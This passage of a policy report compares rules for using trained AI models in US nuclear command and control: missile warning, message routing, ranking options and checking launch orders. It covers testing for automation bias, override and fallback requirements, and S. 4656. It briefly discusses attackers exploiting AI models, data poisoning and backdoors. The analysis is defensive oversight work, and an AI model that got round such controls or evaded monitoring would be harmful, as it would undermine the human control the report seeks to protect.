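| Condition | Missile detection | Message routing on a shared satellite | Ranking options on a display | Checking launch orders | Predicting maintenance |
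|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Companies do something similar | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| People have time to review the output | No | No | Only before a crisis | No | Yes |
| Testers can tell right from wrong answers | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The system works without the model | Yes, if a fixed-rule detector keeps running | Yes, if fixed routes remain | Yes, if staff can also see an unranked list | No | Yes |
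| Something else can limit the worst failure | Partly, through radar | Yes, through other routes | Partly, through advisers | No | Yes |

Maintenance prediction meets every condition. Message routing meets four of the six, although a mistake could delay a launch order in wartime. Lin says the conditions have no common scale and sets no pass mark. He advises only that a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets. A contracting officer who only counted conditions could therefore approve a high-stakes system because it met the others. One remedy would be to require the last two conditions whenever a mistake could have serious consequences.

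The last condition matters a great deal for missile warning. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as an attack would. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to catch the mistake. The tape also fooled conventional computers, so the incident supports requiring an independent check more than it supports banning machine learning.

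### Sorting uses by risk and by their effect on rivals

In their 2021 Nuclear Threat Initiative paper on AI in nuclear-weapon systems, Jill Hruby and M. Nina Miller judge each use by how likely the technology is to fail and whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely if it worked.

Hruby and Miller rate AI for reliable communication as relatively low risk and probably stabilising. If a network could quickly route messages around damage, leaders would have less reason to treat an attack on it as the start of a nuclear war. They would still first watch how such tools perform in less dangerous military systems. A buyer could make this a condition, for instance by requiring several years of service on a conventional network.

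Early warning worries them more, because training data is sparse and a person would have little time to spot a mistake. They think AI could still improve stability when it works with existing satellites and radars, if engineers manage these risks.

Hruby and Miller also rate decision support as relatively low risk, which is harder to accept. Hays puts sorting information for leaders in his medium category, and Lin considers recommending courses of action a poor use of AI because there is often no clear right answer. Part of the disagreement comes from the label, which Hruby and Miller apply both to picking out interesting frames from drone video and to predicting how an adversary would respond to a strike. They also count rule-based software as AI, so their rating covers more than trained models. A rule that allowed "decision support" would allow far too wide a range of uses.

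Their question about stability exposes a gap in any rule that tests only reliability. A trained model that found mobile missile launchers without error, the kind of tool that worries Shanahan, would pass every technical test but could push a country with a small arsenal to prepare to launch on warning. Avin and Amadae's wider ban would keep the model out of nuclear intelligence, whereas most narrower rules would allow it.

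### What should testers measure?

Under case-by-case approval, much depends on the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* asks the Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, to write a common method for assessing AI. The memo proposes testing three things:

- how often a model makes false statements, using data like those it would meet in service;
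- how far operators rely on it, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- how the model and its operators cope with simulated attacks.

The test of operators would provide important missing evidence, because the published experiments on automation bias did not use warning crews on duty. Testers could plant wrong recommendations in a night exercise and count how many the crew accepted. They would need many exercises, though. By the 3/*n* rule for error-free tests, a crew would have to reject about 300 planted mistakes in a row before testers could be 95 per cent confident that it would accept fewer than 1 in 100. After a few exercises the crew would also start looking for the planted mistakes, so the results would overstate how well it catches real ones.

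The test for false statements suits language models better than missile detectors, which produce labels and scores. The memo does not propose a failing score for the test.

It would also put STRATCOM and the Department's AI office in charge of applying the method. STRATCOM understands nuclear operations better than anyone, but it also wants the tools it would be assessing. The Air Force avoids this conflict for launch software by using reviewers who have no ties to the developer.

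A third proposal in the memo would give the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council. The council approves trade-offs in nuclear modernisation, so experts from both offices could object before a design became too expensive to change.

Shanahan argues that no current simulation can fully capture nuclear command during a real crisis, and that exercises are crucial but insufficient. Testers can often show that a model is unfit for nuclear command, but rarely that it is fit.

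### Senator Gillibrand's bill

In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. The bill would forbid a short list of uses and create an approval process for other "high-consequence" ones.

The approval process applies when the military wants to use a system in real operations. If a contractor offered a trained model for missile warning, the Department could buy it and test it in a controlled setting without approval. Before the Department could put the model into service for a high-consequence use, an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to find in writing that it met the bill's requirements.

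These include realistic tests, a legal review and a record of the model's known limits and ways of failing. The Department would also need procedures for operators to override or switch off the model, a fallback for when it failed, logs for later investigation, continuous monitoring and training. For missile warning, the fallback could be the old fixed-threshold detector.

The Department would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances it could wait until 48 hours after deployment. Because the duty applies to categories, a second missile-warning model might enter service without notice.

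Some of the wording would also make it easier for an official in a hurry to do less, because the Department must meet the requirements only "as appropriate to the application" and must test under hostile conditions only "where feasible".

A larger weakness is that the process might not cover missile warning. The bill's definition of high-consequence AI includes uses relating to NC3 only if the secretary of defense designates them. The bill lists uses the secretary must designate, but the list's nuclear entry covers only selecting targets for a nuclear weapon and carrying out its launch or detonation. Another section bans both, so the approving official has nothing to approve under that entry.

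The compulsory list also includes AI that supports lethal targeting, which would probably cover some nuclear planning tools. Whether the rule covered warning software, message routing and launch-order authentication would depend on the secretary. Gillibrand seems to have intended broader coverage, because her office's announcement, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), includes nuclear command and control among the systems that would need approval. Adding "any use in NC3" to the compulsory list would ensure that all of these systems were covered.

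Another problem with the outright ban is that it uses the U.S. Code's definition of AI, which might cover ordinary optimisation software that matches weapons to targets. Lin, however, treats choosing targets in advance as a lower-risk use because planners have time to check the results. Unlike the 2019 proposal, the bill exempts AI for defensive cybersecurity from its bans, so an intrusion monitor could stay in use.

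The bill restricts procurement less than its definitions suggest. A "covered contract" is almost any agreement to develop, train, host or supply AI for the Department, but the term matters only for a clause on reporting incidents. That clause would require suppliers of "frontier" models, large models that the secretary designates as significant for national security, to report theft, poisoned data or a compromised supply chain within 72 hours and a backdoor within seven days. As with the reporting rule in the Senate's defence bill, a small specialist firm would probably not have to report anything.

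S. 4656 still seems to be in committee, according to PolicySoup's tracker page, *Provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Part of it is in the Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027. In *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026), Gillibrand's office lists a ban on AI for nuclear launch or detonation among her successes. But the committee left out her ban on AI for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

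Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in November that Democrats were poised to control both chambers in the next Congress, so Gillibrand may have a better chance if she reintroduces the bill.

### Five rules applied to the same equipment

The proposals suggest five possible rules for trained models:

- **Ban across NC4ISR.** This is Avin and Amadae's exclusion.
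- **Ban in core NC3.** Officials list the warning systems, command posts and equipment that carries orders, and keep trained models out of everything on the list. Intelligence systems are not on it.
- **Ban by function.** Trained models may not be the only source of a missile alert, discard warning reports before a person can see them, select nuclear targets or rank responses, or create, check or withhold a launch order. They may do other jobs.
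- **Case-by-case approval.** Every use in NC3 goes through a process like the one in S. 4656.
- **Human decision only.** A person must decide to launch, and no other limit applies.

The wording of the function ban is illustrative, and nobody has proposed it in this form. The table shows how each rule would treat a trained model in the five components. The NC4ISR column follows Avin and Amadae's text where the text is clear, and the other entries are inferences.

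| Component | Ban across NC4ISR | Ban in core NC3 | Ban by function | Case-by-case approval | Human decision only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile detection | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed as a second opinion. Prove that fixed-rule alerts work without it | Prove accuracy under attack and a working fallback | Allowed |
| Message routing on a shared satellite | Blocked if the satellite counts as NC3 | Blocked if the satellite is on the list | Allowed. Prove that it cannot hold back an order | Prove that orders arrive when the model fails | Allowed |
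| Ranking options on a display | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Prove that officers notice bad rankings under pressure | Allowed |
| Checking launch orders | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Prove that it rejects forged orders and accepts genuine ones | Allowed, but nuclear certification would probably stop it |
| Predicting maintenance | Allowed, with procurement guidelines | Allowed if it runs on separate computers | Allowed | Prove that routine servicing can continue without it | Allowed |

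Where a rule blocks trained models, the supplier must still prove that its product contains none, with all the difficulties that involves.

The human-decision rule has almost no downside and blocks none of these uses. Lin describes a command chain in which AI handles every step from the raw sensor data to a confident recommendation, and the leader sees only that recommendation. A person still decides, so the chain satisfies the rule. Lin also writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch, but Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode comes close enough to make the rule worth having.

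Officials may also want to loosen human control in the steps before the launch decision. Hruby and Miller report that in February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued that people should supervise nuclear missile detection rather than take part in each step, because machines are faster. A rule that protected only the launch decision would allow this.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard could be having officers record their own assessment before they see the software's.

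The two system-wide bans treat the five components almost identically. They differ mainly upstream, where a core ban would allow an analyst's chatbot or Project Maven. This would avoid a lot of expense and argument, but it gives up protection where Shanahan expects AI to have the most influence. Keeping the core separate from other systems is also becoming harder. Hruby and Miller quote General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who said in 2020 that NC3 and the new command network for conventional forces would have to inform each other. A core ban could keep trained models off the nuclear computers while still letting their output arrive over the conventional network.

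The function ban keeps several useful tools that the wider bans would remove, including the alert-only intrusion monitor and a second missile detector that can check the existing one. It also applies wherever the software runs, so an officer could not avoid it by using an office chatbot to rank responses. But it would be harder to draft than it looks, because a display also ranks options when it sorts them by "time required" or highlights one in green. The rule would have to cover any ordering or emphasis that a trained model produces.

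Avin and Amadae could object that a function ban protects decisions but leaves computers open to attack. Even a harmless maintenance model gives attackers another way in, and an attacker who took control of it might reach warning software on the same machine. Buyers could reduce this danger with separate hardware and one-way links. A missile detector used as a second check would then need some way to show its results, such as a separate screen.

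A function ban with case-by-case approval for the remaining uses would probably give most of the protection against bad launch decisions at a much lower cost than a ban across NC4ISR. It would keep trained models out of the jobs where mistakes are hardest to detect or contain. Compared with the broader ban, it would do less about AI in ordinary intelligence work and leave somewhat more software for an attacker to exploit.

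### Approvals under pressure and bans with waivers

One objection to case-by-case approval is that approvals will become easier to get. Commanders want new tools, contractors want sales, and reviewers who refuse a system may get the blame if a rival fields one first. Contractors can also apply again after a refusal. If reviewers had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model on each attempt, a contractor would have a 41 per cent chance of getting it approved within five attempts.

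There are already signs of this pressure. The Senate committee's defence bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that AI systems work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the same bill directs the Department to prepare for using AI agents "at scale and speed". Congress could restore the money, and agents for office work need not affect nuclear command. Still, a small test office with a growing queue would have to test each system less thoroughly or delay them all. Independent audits, which the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends for AI in nuclear operations, might at least reveal that standards were falling.

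Supporters of case-by-case approval can reply that bans weaken too, because officials grant waivers when a ban blocks something they badly want. A waiver may even allow a model to be used with less scrutiny than case-by-case approval would require. Under S. 4656, an official would need test results, a fallback and logs to approve a model. An official waiving a ban might need only to declare that national security required it, unless Congress applied the same requirements to waivers.

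A ban still has one advantage over an approval process, which is that the programme office must justify an exception instead of a reviewer with doubts having to justify a refusal. If nobody acts, the model stays out of the command system.

Gillibrand's bill allows exceptions under demanding conditions, but only for conventional autonomous weapons. To field a weapon that the bill forbids, the secretary would have to explain to Congress why systems with more human control could not do the job. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. The permission would expire after three years. Special procedures would limit Senate debate to ten hours, so opponents could not block the request by delaying it.

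Congress could use the same procedure for a function ban in nuclear command. A programme office would struggle to get an exception quietly or renew it routinely. The main difficulty would be secrecy, because publicly naming a warning system and the job its model does could help an attacker. Congress could put those details in a classified annex, but then outside experts could not judge whether the exception was justified.
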